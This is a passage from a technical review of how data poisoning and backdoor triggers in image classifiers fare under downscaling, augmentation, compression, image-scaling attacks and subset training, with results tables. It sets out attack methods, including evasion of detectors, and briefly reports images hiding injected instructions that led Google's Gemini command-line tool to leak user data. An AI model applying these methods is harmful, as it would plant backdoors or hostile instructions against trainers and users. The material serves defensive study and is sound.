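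An attacker can prepare for ShrinkPad by shrinking the poisoned training images by varying amounts, so that the model learns the trigger at several sizes and positions. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, attacks that allowed for up to 4 pixels of shrinking kept a high success rate until the defender shrank the images by more than 4 pixels. The defender then has to shrink images further than the attacker expected, which lowers accuracy further. Applying ShrinkPad to every training image as well could help the attacker by teaching the model to recognise the trigger wherever it appears.

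Other test-time defences do remove detail. *Lite-BD* (2026) shrinks each image, enlarges it again with a neural network that fills in plausible detail, then filters the result by frequency. On CIFAR-10, stronger shrinking lowered both the attack success rate and the model's accuracy, and the paper recommends an intermediate setting. This is one of the few direct tests of downscaling against backdoors, but the model had already learned the trigger, so the test doesn't show whether training on smaller images would prevent the backdoor.

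Removing enough image detail to weaken a backdoor can reduce accuracy too much. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested several image transformations against a coloured 2-by-2-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. The strong ones reduced the attack success rate, but also reduced accuracy on clean images by an unacceptable amount. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) blurred test images to counter a backdoor that passes from a general-purpose model to models adapted from it. The attack success rate fell faster than accuracy, but accuracy had dropped below 65% by the time the attack success rate was below 20%.

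### Flips and crops during training

Random flips and crops were also associated with much weaker attacks in the experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Feature collision alters training images until a network's internal response to them resembles its response to the target photograph. Convex polytope alters several images so that the response to the target is a weighted average of the responses to them. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, before and after the researchers added augmentation and a standard rescaling of pixel values. Adam and SGD are two common methods for updating a network's weights:

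| Attack | Original set-up | Augmentation with Adam | Augmentation with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 42 | 51 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 37 | 19 or 12 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | – | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | – | 11 |

The paper's main text gives 19% for convex polytope with SGD, while its appendix gives 12%. The original tests of both targeted poisons used Adam, so the Adam figures are a better measure of augmentation than the SGD figures, which also reflect the change in training method. For convex polytope, the original setup already included the rescaling, so the drop from 88% to 37% reflects augmentation alone.

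The cause of even this drop is unclear. According to the appendix, the augmentation was used in pre-training, before the network trained on poisoned images. The attacks may therefore have weakened because the networks had learned better features, rather than because flips and crops disrupted the poison. Augmentation and the other changes raised the small network's clean accuracy in the feature-collision test from 74% to between 82% and 86%.

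The clean-label backdoor is a clearer case because its victim trains from scratch on the poisoned images. A crop can cut off the trigger patch, and a flip can move it to the other side of the image. To counter this, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) proposes placing a copy of the trigger in all four corners. The same paper describes using a faint patch in the training images and a full-strength one at test time. This could also help the attack survive downscaling or mild compression, because the model would need to learn only a weakened trigger and would be tested with a much stronger one.

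None of these experiments shows that removing detail stops a targeted poison. They do suggest that results from training without augmentation overstate the threat to models trained the usual way, with augmentation. An experiment on downscaling should therefore include augmentation in its baseline. Otherwise, researchers could credit downscaling with weakening a poison that augmentation would have weakened anyway.

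### Why the benchmark can't settle the question

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested attacks under common rules on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with a budget of 8 levels. One result seems to show that higher resolution helps the poisoner. Bullseye Polytope, a later version of convex polytope, succeeded in 2.33% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 44% on TinyImageNet when the victim trained from scratch. But much more than the image size changed:

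| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image size (pixels) | 32 by 32 | 64 by 64 |
| Classes | 10 | 200 |
| Poisoned images | 500 | 250 |
| Share of training set | 1% | 0.25% |
| Share of the class they come from | 10% | 50% |
| Victim network | average of three | VGG16 only |
| Trials | 100 per network | 25 |
| Bullseye Polytope success | 2.33% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew success | 26% | 32% |
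| Feature collision success | 1.33% | 4% |

The attacker poisons images from only one class. TinyImageNet has just 500 training images per class, so half of that class was poisoned, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. The overall poisoning rate was lower on TinyImageNet, which by itself should make the attack harder.

The attacker also had an advantage on TinyImageNet because the surrogate and the victim were both VGG16. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a ResNet-18, and the average includes two victims of other designs. This mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because Bullseye Polytope reached only 3% on CIFAR-10 even when the victim was also a ResNet-18. In the same comparison, *Witches' Brew* reached 45% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim and 32% on TinyImageNet.

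The other attacks don't support a general effect of resolution either. Convex polytope and both backdoors had success rates below 3% on each dataset, and the standard error for Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet was about 10 percentage points. Dataset size may also affect the results, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rates can change with dataset size even when the poisoning rate is fixed. To isolate resolution, researchers would need to shrink the same poisoned TinyImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, then train the same network on both versions.

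### Invisible triggers under lossy compression

The best evidence that losing detail can stop a backdoor comes from *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* by Li, Chen and Chen (2026). They point out that most studies give poisoned pixels directly to the victim, whereas images in real datasets have usually been compressed. They poisoned CIFAR-10, a set of German road signs and a set of faces, all resized to 64 by 64 pixels, then compressed both the poisoned and clean images before training.

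They tested three invisible triggers. FTrojan makes small changes in the frequency domain that spread over the image, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. Li and colleagues describe all three as highly successful without compression. With a ResNet-18 and a learned codec, a neural network that compresses images, they measured these success rates, in percent:

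| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.53 | 30.61 | 31.16 |
| WaNet | 77.58 | 72.32 | 79.00 |
| BppAttack | 44.17 | 42.25 | 32.73 |

Compression nearly eliminated FTrojan on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give an attack success rate of about 10%. Ordinary JPEG gave similar rates on that dataset: 10.82% for FTrojan, 73.29% for WaNet and 43.92% for BppAttack.

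Two clean-label backdoors that use optimised perturbations as triggers also had low success rates after compression, at 10.04% and 17.27% on road signs. Even attacks that use compression artefacts as a trigger mostly failed, with success rates of 23.20% and 27.10% on CIFAR-10. These attacks rely on a difference between compressed poisoned images and uncompressed clean ones, and compressing every image removes much of that difference.

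Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss of high-frequency detail. Invisible triggers lie in fine texture, which people hardly notice and lossy codecs discard first. When the researchers removed high frequencies from poisoned test images with a Fourier transform, which separates an image into its spatial frequencies, attack success fell considerably. They say WaNet survives better because its trigger is a warp, which changes shapes and is less sensitive to compression.

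The explanation is plausible but incomplete. After the same compression, WaNet succeeded in 77.58% of attempts on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but in only 16.74% with MobileNetV2, a smaller network. The frequency of the trigger can't account for the difference, because both networks trained on images with the same kind of trigger. Success must also depend on how readily a network learns what remains of the trigger.

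### Steering the encoder

An attacker who expects compression can try to influence what it discards. Many codecs support region-of-interest coding, which stores some parts of an image more precisely than others, for example to keep a face sharp while saving space on the background. Li and colleagues use it for two attacks, and the resulting files open normally in the victim's unmodified decoder.

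The reactivation attack keeps an existing trigger alive by spending more bits where the poisoned image has fine detail. These are the success rates with a ResNet-18, in percent, after ordinary compression and after steered compression:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.53 → 94.91 | 30.61 → 89.34 | 31.16 → 92.25 |
| WaNet | 77.58 → 98.43 | 72.32 → 93.85 | 79.00 → 98.85 |
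| BppAttack | 44.17 → 96.23 | 42.25 → 87.23 | 32.73 → 95.97 |

The method helped the two clean-label backdoors less, raising their success rates from 10.04% to 45.24% and from 17.27% to 50.26%. It also needs a learned codec with fine control over individual pixels, which limits its use with ordinary web images.

Uneven compression could itself become a trigger, so Li and colleagues also compressed the clean images unevenly. This precaution only partly worked, as the attack still succeeded in 41% to 48% of attempts when they kept the steering but left out the original trigger. They conclude that the method mainly preserves the original trigger, but the steering clearly adds a signal of its own.

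The compression-adapted attack uses this signal alone as its trigger. The attacker varies the precision of the compression across the image, so that some areas keep slightly more fine detail than others, in an arrangement such as a checkerboard. Clean images are compressed uniformly, so the network learns to associate the uneven detail with the attacker's label. With a ResNet-18, the attack reached 100% success on all three datasets, and 98.91% on CIFAR-10 when only 2% of the training images were poisoned. It also works with conventional codecs such as JPEG, where its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.23%.

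Both attacks assume that the attacker controls how the poisoned images are encoded. This is realistic for someone who releases a finished dataset, but less realistic for someone who uploads photographs to a website that re-encodes them. The attacker must also encode the test images meant to activate the backdoor, so a trigger made of uneven compression, unlike a sticker on a road sign, can't reach a model that receives pictures straight from its own camera.

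But the attacker doesn't need to control the clean images. When Li and colleagues replaced the clean road-sign images with uncompressed ones, the reactivated FTrojan trigger succeeded in 90.02% of attempts and the compression-adapted attack in 100%.

Attackers can also adapt by including a codec when they optimise the trigger, much as poisoners do against JPEG in availability attacks. For one clean-label backdoor, this raised the success rate on road signs from 23.54% to 67.53%. With a different learned codec, the same trigger's success rate fell to 11.07%, so an attacker who guesses the wrong codec may gain nothing.

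### Can the trainer undo the steering?

A trainer can compress the images again with settings the attacker didn't choose. Li and colleagues tested this with JPEG on the road signs. The adapted attack used either a coarse checkerboard, with two tiles along each side of the image, or a finer one with eight. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Attack | No recompression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
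|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivated FTrojan | 89.34 | 25.56 | 17.87 | 10.83 |
| Adapted, fine checkerboard | 100 | 96.57 | 88.87 | 73.27 |
| Adapted, coarse checkerboard | 100 | 97.08 | 95.65 | 79.59 |

Recompression largely undoes reactivation, because the original trigger still consists of fragile detail and the attacker no longer chooses which parts to protect. It is much less effective against the adapted attack, which still succeeded at least 73% of the time at quality 50. Recompression at that quality also lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 to 9 percentage points across the attacks.

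Blurring is closer to downscaling. In another test, Li and colleagues blurred all the training images with a Gaussian filter. A 7-by-7 window reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 80.73% for the fine checkerboard and to 96.21% for the coarse one. They don't report how much the blur reduced accuracy. When they blurred only the test images, with a 3-by-3 window, the adapted attack still succeeded 98.72% of the time.

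The researchers resized every image to 64 pixels before the attack and trained on images of that size, so they did not test downscaling by the trainer. Downscaling would probably weaken the adapted attack more than a mild blur does, because it discards high frequencies while blurring only reduces them. Making the tiles larger protects their outline, but the tiles still differ in how much fine detail they keep. If the attacker compresses a photograph thousands of pixels wide and the trainer shrinks it to 224 pixels, much of that difference could disappear. Some of it would remain if the compression also damaged coarser detail.

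The coarse checkerboard survives treatment best but is also easier to detect. When trained and tested on the same pattern, a simple detector reached a balanced accuracy of 86.9% on the coarse checkerboard and 71.0% on the fine one, where guessing would score 50%. When trained on the fine pattern, it reached only 60.5% on the coarse one, so the detector is less useful to someone training a vision model who doesn't know which pattern to expect.

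Retraining on trusted images may be a better use of effort than removing image detail, at least against simpler triggers. Truong and colleagues briefly retrained their backdoored models on a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. Attack success rates fell to 18% or less for every trigger, including the black squares, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Downscaling would preserve those squares. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* shows that downscaling can even reveal a trigger hidden in the full-size image.

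## Can downscaling itself bring the poison in?

Downscaling can bring the poison in if the program that shrinks the images ignores most of their pixels. An attacker can then alter only the pixels the program uses, so that a harmless-looking photograph becomes a different picture when it shrinks. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack. In a training set, it can hide a trigger from people who inspect the full-size images, while the network learns from small copies that show the trigger clearly. Averaging all the pixels makes this attack very hard to conceal, but still lets some poisons through.

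### How to hide a picture in a photograph

The attacker starts with a large photograph $x$ and a small picture $t$ that the network should receive. With $g$ again for the trainer's downscaling, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the photograph shrink to the picture:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad |g(x+\delta)-t|\le\tau\ \text{ at every pixel}$$

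Here $\tau$ is a tolerance, for example one brightness level, and all pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. The squared size of the change is a rough measure of how visible it is. Because downscaling is a weighted sum of pixels, standard optimisation software can solve this problem directly. The problem doesn't depend on the network, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model and only needs to know the trainer's downscaling method and output image size.

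The change can be small because many downscaling methods read few of the original pixels. When a program shrinks an image from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32, each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one of the 64. Bilinear interpolation without anti-aliasing mixes at most the four closest to the new pixel's centre, while area averaging uses all 64.

If the downscaling program gives equal weight to the pixels it reads, the smallest change that makes one pixel of the small image 80 levels darker is to darken each pixel it reads for that point by 80 levels. Averaged over the corresponding block of 64 pixels in the photograph, that is a change of 1.25 levels for nearest-neighbour sampling, 5 levels for four-pixel bilinear interpolation and 80 levels for area averaging. With nearest-neighbour sampling, an attacker can replace the entire small image by altering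 at most 1,024 of the photograph's 65,536 pixels, or add a 4-by-4-pixel trigger by altering 16.

In a larger photograph, the attacker can change an even smaller share of the pixels, because doubling the width and height cuts the share that downscaling reads to a quarter. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, altered a 3,744 by 6,660 photograph of a sloth so that it became a shark when downscaled to 299 by 299. Lohn used no optimisation and copied each pixel of the shark into the four positions that bilinear interpolation would read. By that count, less than 1.5% of the photograph's pixels changed. Lohn also hid a third picture in the same file, a boat that appears when the image is downscaled to 224 by 224, the input size of another common classifier.

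### The same file, shrunk two ways

An attacker might hide a black square in a bright part of a 256-pixel photograph, where pixel values are around 200. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from each block, so the attacker sets only that pixel to 0.

If the trainer uses nearest-neighbour sampling, the 32-pixel image contains a solid black square. If the trainer averages each block, the square is only about 3 levels darker than its surroundings, because one black pixel in 64 lowers the average by 200/64. The scaling algorithm therefore determines whether downscaling weakens this trigger or reveals it to the model.

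### How researchers found the weakness

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, demonstrated the attack on the default scaling functions of three deep-learning frameworks. They suspected that developers worried little about poisoning because the developers expected people to spot mislabelled images by eye. In their simplest example, nearest-neighbour sampling shrinks a 4-by-4 image to 2 by 2 by copying four pixels and ignoring the other twelve. An attacker can therefore use the twelve ignored pixels to disguise the four that are copied. When they attacked a sample program from Caffe, one of the frameworks, two pictures that looked like sheep became a wolf and a lynx in the classifier's 224-pixel input.

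As remedies, Xiao and colleagues suggested rejecting images of the wrong size, comparing colours before and after scaling, or switching to a scaling method that reads more pixels, such as bicubic interpolation. Later attacks got past the colour comparison and some versions of bicubic interpolation.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), traced the weakness to two numbers. The scaling ratio $\beta$ is the width of the large image divided by that of the small one. The kernel width $\sigma$ is the width of the window of pixels that the program reads around each sampling point. With equal values in both directions, the share of pixels that the program reads is at most

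$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

In the versions of OpenCV (an image-processing library) and TensorFlow (a machine-learning framework) that the researchers examined, the window was 2 pixels wide for bilinear interpolation and 4 for bicubic, regardless of the photograph's size. At a ratio of 8, even bicubic interpolation reads at most a quarter of the pixels. The researchers describe the attack as deliberate aliasing because the altered pixels repeat at the program's exact sampling interval.

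They also found that bilinear and bicubic interpolation sometimes use only a single pixel, as nearest-neighbour sampling does, which helps the attacker. This happens at ratios where the sampling point falls exactly on a pixel, so that its neighbours get a weight of zero. In TensorFlow it happened at every whole-number ratio, and in OpenCV at odd whole-number ratios. An attacker who controls the size of the photograph can choose such a ratio. The sheep pictures of 2017 were exactly three times as long as the classifier's input along one side, so this probably helped them work.

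### A poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10

In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck used the method to conceal two known poisons. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels to 256, hid the poison in them, and shrank them back to 32 with TensorFlow's bilinear interpolation for a small convolutional network. They trained the network on 40,000 images and validated it on another 10,000.

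The first poison was a *BadNets* backdoor, in which the attacker adds a black square to the lower-left corner of some training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. Quiring and Rieck tried each of the ten classes. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded almost every time, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Hiding the square in the test images, or in both the test and training images, did not lower the success rate.

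These two versions suit different attackers. A contractor who trains a model for a client can poison it openly, but may later want to hide the trigger from anyone who examines the pictures sent to the model. An insider who can alter the training data but not the training process needs to hide the trigger in the dataset. The insider can then activate the backdoor with a visible object in the real world, without an image-scaling attack.

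The second poison blends the photograph that the model is meant to misclassify into training images of another class. A picture of a dog might make up 30% of each pixel's value in a set of cat photographs, which all keep the label "cat". In the original attack, a careful observer can see a faint dog. In the new version, the full-size image shows only the cat, and the dog appears after downscaling. Across 50 random pairs of classes, hiding the blend only slightly affected the attack's success.

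The blend was harder to see than the black square. The square differs sharply from its surroundings, so hiding it leaves a small area of unusual noise that a viewer may miss at a glance but can see on closer inspection. The blend makes weaker changes across the whole picture, and Quiring and Rieck report that they could not see these changes even on close inspection.

Automatic detection had the opposite problem. Quiring and Rieck tried two existing detectors that shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. One compares histograms of brightness, and the other compares how far pixels of each brightness lie from the centre of the picture. Neither detected the hidden squares reliably, because the squares left most of the image unchanged. The histogram method caught 94.5% of the blended images and the other method caught 48.2%, with thresholds set to flag 1% of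 clean images by mistake.

They then designed an adaptive version. Before hiding a blended picture, they matched its brightness histogram to the photograph's, and kept only the images for which this worked best. This markedly reduced the detection rate of both methods and hardly affected the poison.

The experiment shows that a poison can be hidden without being weakened, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The scaling ratio was exactly 8, so TensorFlow's bilinear interpolation used only one pixel from each 8-by-8 block. Quiring and Rieck also assume that the attacker knows the scaling method and the network's input size, which is more plausible for an insider than for a stranger who posts pictures online.

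### Traffic signs and a yellow sticker

In *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, Reif (2024) tested the insider's version with a physical trigger. Reif enlarged German road-sign images to 800 by 800 pixels, then shrank them to 64 by 64 with nearest-neighbour sampling, which keeps about one pixel in 156. The hidden trigger was a yellow rectangle or ellipse that varied in size, shade and position so that the model would learn to recognise yellow stickers in general. Reif labelled every poisoned image as a 100 km/h speed limit sign.

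With 5% of the images poisoned, the model gave that label to 99.03% of test images with the trigger, compared with 3.31% for a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary signs was 97.08%, compared with 97.14% for the clean model. Reif then put yellow stickers on real signs, and the model classified photographs of them as 100 km/h limits. Pink and green stickers did not have this effect. This demonstration used a few examples and doesn't provide a success rate.

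A clean-label version required poisoning a larger share of one class. Reif hid a green rectangle only in images that already belonged to the target class. The attack succeeded in 22.85% of attempts when 5% of that class was poisoned, 79.26% at 10% and 99.81% at 50%.

The method can conceal other poisons too. When Reif hid WaNet's slight warping in 10% of the training images, the attack succeeded in 96.09% of attempts. In another test, the hidden picture replaced the whole sign, so downscaling turned signs from each of two classes into the other. The trained model confused the two classes in more than 98% of cases, even though every label matched the full-size picture. Its overall accuracy on clean images fell to 84.94%, so a trainer with a trustworthy test set would notice the drop.

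### Why the exact size matters

The hidden picture appears properly only if the trainer samples the positions that the attacker altered. When Lohn resized the sloth picture to 298 or 300 pixels instead of 299, parts of the shark remained only in the corners. In a larger test, VGG16, which takes 224-pixel images, never recognised the pictures Lohn had hidden for a 299-pixel network. But the stray pixels lowered its accuracy on the visible photographs from 71.3% to 34.3%.

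Ordinary augmentation may therefore disrupt many of these attacks, since random crops taken before resizing change the scaling ratio and the position of the sampling grid. Reif lists cropping among the known remedies for this reason. Reif's own rotation and cropping probably didn't hinder the attack, because it altered images that had already been augmented. Neither poisoning experiment tested fresh random crops of the full-size poisoned images, so the reported success rates apply to trainers who resize the whole picture first.

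A website that resizes uploads would also disturb the alignment. An attacker who serves the original file from an expired domain avoids this problem but still has to guess the trainer's settings. Guessing is easier when many people use the same few input sizes and libraries.

### Would anyone notice?

Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to name what they saw in attacked photographs, choosing from the class of the visible photograph, that of the hidden picture and an unrelated class. In attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed the hidden picture in most images when the scaling ratio was above 5. They always saw it in attacks on bilinear and bicubic interpolation in Pillow, another image library, because Pillow reads many more pixels and the attacker has to alter them all.

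Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, gave 78 participants, mostly computer-science students, a reason to be suspicious by asking them why a colleague's classifier of cats and dogs performed badly. The sample training images all contained hidden pictures, and the researchers had chosen strongly contrasting pairs of pictures that left conspicuous dots. Most participants correctly blamed the images, but usually for the wrong reasons, such as dogs that looked too much like cats. Only two said that somebody had tampered with the images, and five more mentioned noise.

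Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack to participants and showed them three attacked and four untouched images. On average, participants marked an attacked image as suspicious 57% of the time and an untouched one 37%. Knowing about the attack helped, but a trainer who relied on these judgements would keep many poisoned images and discard many good ones. Professional auditors might do better, as the participants averaged less than five months of industry experience.

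### Making every pixel count

The simplest remedy is area averaging. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against it. One spreads the change over all the pixels of a block, and the other pushes as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both attacks always produced the intended image after downscaling, but neither could hide it in the full-size image. The second attack usually had to change about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%.

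It needs so many because each pixel can only be brightened so far. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a block's average from 100 to 180. Changing a pixel from 100 to the maximum of 255 adds 155 levels, so just over half of the pixels have to change to raise the average by 80. Even when the researchers let the attacker pick the photograph that best matched the hidden picture, the changes remained obvious.

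Area averaging therefore exposes the attacker's changes, but doesn't stop them from affecting the network. A visible patch survives averaging, and so does a faint perturbation that is constant over each block. Changed labels remain wrong after the trigger is removed, as Reif points out, so the model can still lose some accuracy.

Anti-aliasing gives similar protection and may already be available as a setting. Lohn tested it in TensorFlow with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each containing another photograph designed to appear at 299 pixels. The target was InceptionV3, a network that takes images of this size. These are the percentages of images to which the two networks gave the label of the visible or the hidden photograph:

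| Images and scaling | InceptionV3: visible | InceptionV3: hidden | VGG16: visible | VGG16: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, default | 86.9 | 0.2 | 71.3 | 0.1 |
| Attacked, default | 0.2 | 86.6 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Clean, anti-aliased | 85.0 | 0.2 | 69.0 | 0.1 |
| Attacked, anti-aliased | 82.1 | 0.3 | 67.7 | 0.1 |

With the default setting, InceptionV3 almost always classified the hidden photograph. Anti-aliasing reduced that rate to chance, but also lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. Lohn attributes this loss to slight blurring. The networks were already trained, so the loss might be smaller for a trainer who uses anti-aliasing from the start, as the results of Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest. Lohn also found that anti-aliasing could be orders of magnitude slower on large images.

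A trainer who has to keep a vulnerable scaling method can repair each photograph before downscaling it. Quiring and colleagues replace every pixel that the scaling program will read with the median of the surrounding pixels that it won't read. If the attacker altered only the pixels the program reads, this removes the hidden picture entirely, whereas averaging leaves faint traces. After attacked photographs were repaired, a VGG19 network gave the same answer as for the originals in at least 99.6% of cases. Repairing unaltered photographs preserved the network's answer in at least 98.9% of cases.

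Attackers can also alter the surrounding pixels. The median filter blocked the hidden picture until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear traces. A faster version copies a random neighbouring pixel instead of computing the median, but it recovered the original answer in only 88% to 98% of cases.

These tests used whole hidden pictures and already trained classifiers. They did not train a network on the repaired or averaged images, so a faint trace of a trigger, repeated across thousands of images, might still create a backdoor. The 3 levels that remain of the black square in the earlier example would be much harder to learn than the original 200, but these studies did not measure how much harder.

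### Which libraries read every pixel?

The same method name can mean different things in different libraries. Applying the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code to a reduction from 256 pixels to 32 gives these numbers of pixels read for each new pixel, ignoring the edges of the image:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
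| Bilinear | 4 | 1 | 256 |
| Bicubic | 16 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Area | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Pillow's numbers exceed 64 because its windows grow with the scaling ratio and overlap. When the researchers adapted their attack to hide pictures from people despite this overlap, its success rate fell to 0% for bilinear interpolation and 0.83% for bicubic. TensorFlow's bilinear and bicubic numbers are low because the ratio here is a whole number.

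Bilinear interpolation was the default in Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow in 2020. PyTorch was safer because it used Pillow to resize images, but a programmer who called Pillow 6.0 directly got nearest-neighbour sampling by default. Lohn also classed the defaults of TensorFlow and OpenCV as vulnerable that year. Scikit-image, a library for scientific image processing, applied anti-aliasing by default, although users could switch it off.

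These defaults are from 2020 versions and may have changed. A trainer can check any version by adapting a method that Lohn used to illustrate anti-aliasing. The trainer starts with a black image, turns one pixel white at a time, shrinks the image and records whether the result changes. If most white pixels have no effect on the result, the program isn't reading them.

Commercial systems were still vulnerable in 2025. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images whose hidden written instructions became legible only when an AI system shrank the images. The security firm used them to extract a user's private data through Google's Gemini command-line tool, and reports that other Google products and the AI assistant Genspark were also vulnerable. SecurityWeek notes that users of a command-line tool may never see the shrunken image. The attack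 targets finished models, not their training data, but it exploits the same difference between the file a person sees and the image a model receives.

According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image the model will process. Refusing large files would be impractical for most training sets. Inspecting the images after downscaling is easier and would expose a hidden black square or yellow sticker, but not a trigger that is also invisible in the small image.

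### Finding hidden pictures in a dataset

Safe scaling blocks the attack but doesn't reveal that anyone tried it, so a trainer who wants to know whether a dataset is trustworthy also needs a detector. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compared existing detectors with several new ones on ImageNet photographs.

Their best detectors look for the regular grid of altered pixels. A grid produces sharp peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, and its spacing depends on the scaling ratio, so a defender can calculate where the peaks should appear. The "peak spectrum" detector measures how strong the spectrum is at those positions. "Peak distance" checks how close the strongest peaks lie to them. A third approach repairs the sampled pixels and compares the result with the original file. These are the average detection accuracies in percent,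 where guessing would give 50%:

| Detector | Whole picture hidden | 30% blend hidden | Black-square trigger hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.00 | 99.73 | 80.98 |
| Peak spectrum | 99.90 | 99.71 | 89.81 |
| Repair and compare | 99.80 | 93.47 | 50.15 |
| Older histogram method | 98.85 | 92.54 | 50.44 |

Small triggers are again the hardest to find because they alter few pixels. Two versions of the repair method that examine the image patch by patch reached about 76% on the black square. For a rainbow-coloured square, accuracy with the peak spectrum fell to 78.77%, probably because its mixed colours produce weaker peaks. Reif adds that the spectrum of an ordinary downscaled or low-quality image can have similar irregularities, so a suspicious spectrum doesn't prove an attack.

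An attacker who knows about the peak detectors can evade them. In the 2023 tests, Quiring and colleagues cut the strength of the expected peaks to a fifth. For small triggers, detection accuracy fell from 87.05% to 48.50%, while the trigger's success rate stayed at about 77%. The same cut did more to weaken attacks that hid a whole picture, lowering their success rate from 100% to 83.71% and reducing the altered photographs' brightness and contrast.

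Comparing the photograph with a shrunken and re-enlarged copy should be harder to evade. Enlarging an image uses all of its pixels, so any picture that downscaling reveals must also appear in the enlarged copy. The comparison has to be made pixel by pixel, because the adaptive attack of 2020 showed that a histogram can be fooled. This works for whole pictures but misses small triggers. The only alternative for those is the patch-by-patch detectors, and the researchers warn that an attacker might evade them by spreading a trigger over several patches, though they did not test this.

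## Does training on fewer images weaken a poison?

Training on a random subset of the images weakens some poisons and strengthens others, so it isn't a dependable defence. It works best against attacks that rely on a handful of images, because the subset may include none of them. Removing clean images but keeping the poisoned ones can make an attack much more successful.

A trainer can end up with a smaller dataset in three ways. Drawing images at random keeps the poisoning rate about the same. Leaving out only clean images, for instance by dropping a trustworthy but expensive source, raises the rate. Selecting images by a rule can raise or lower it, depending on whether the rule keeps a larger share of the poisoned images or of the clean ones.

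### What a random subset leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains $m$ poisoned images and the trainer keeps a random fraction $q$ of all images. On average $qm$ poisoned images remain, and the chance that none remains is approximately

$$(1-q)^m$$

In the earlier example of 500 poisoned images among 50,000, keeping 10% will usually leave between 37 and 63 of them. With only 5 poisoned images, the chance that none remains is $0.9^5$, or 59%. These are the chances of dropping every poisoned image, in percent:

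| Poisoned images | Keep 50% | Keep 10% | Keep 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 72.9 | 97.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 59.0 | 95.1 |
| 20 | under 0.1 | 12.2 | 81.8 |
| 300 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 4.9 |

Some attacks need very few images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models that learn to match photographs with captions. They added three copies of one photograph, with false captions, to a collection of 3 million images, and the trained model gave that photograph the attacker's label in 40% of trials. A random tenth of the collection would probably have contained none of the three copies.

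A poison spread over 20 images is harder to avoid by training on fewer images. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a faint checkerboard of up to 10 brightness levels to 20 CIFAR-10 images and left their labels correct. The resulting backdoor succeeded in 95.72% of attempts. Training on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 would leave out all 20 images only about one time in eight, and the model would lose a lot of accuracy. Lower resolution looks more promising, since averaging 2-by-2 blocks of pixels should cancel a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel.

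### The same rate at different sizes

If some poisoned images remain, the result depends on whether the attack needs a certain number of them or a certain share of the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of them poisoned, to all 50,000, with 500 poisoned. These are some of the success rates, rounded to whole percentages:

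| Attack | 500 images | 5,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 76 | 72 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 88 | 76 | 55 | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 92 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26 | 50 | 56 | 59 | 53 |

Training on fewer images has no consistent effect across attacks, but it strongly affects some of them. Cutting the dataset from 50,000 images to 20,000 nearly eliminates the clean-label backdoor but makes the convex polytope attack about three times as successful. A trainer who doesn't know which attack is present can't tell whether a smaller random subset will help.

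Differences in training may explain part of this. With the clean-label backdoor, a network trained from scratch has to learn the trigger, which may take a few hundred examples. Convex polytope targets a network already trained on clean images, and only the last layer is trained on the poisoned set. Its original tests used small training sets, so the attack may be better suited to them.

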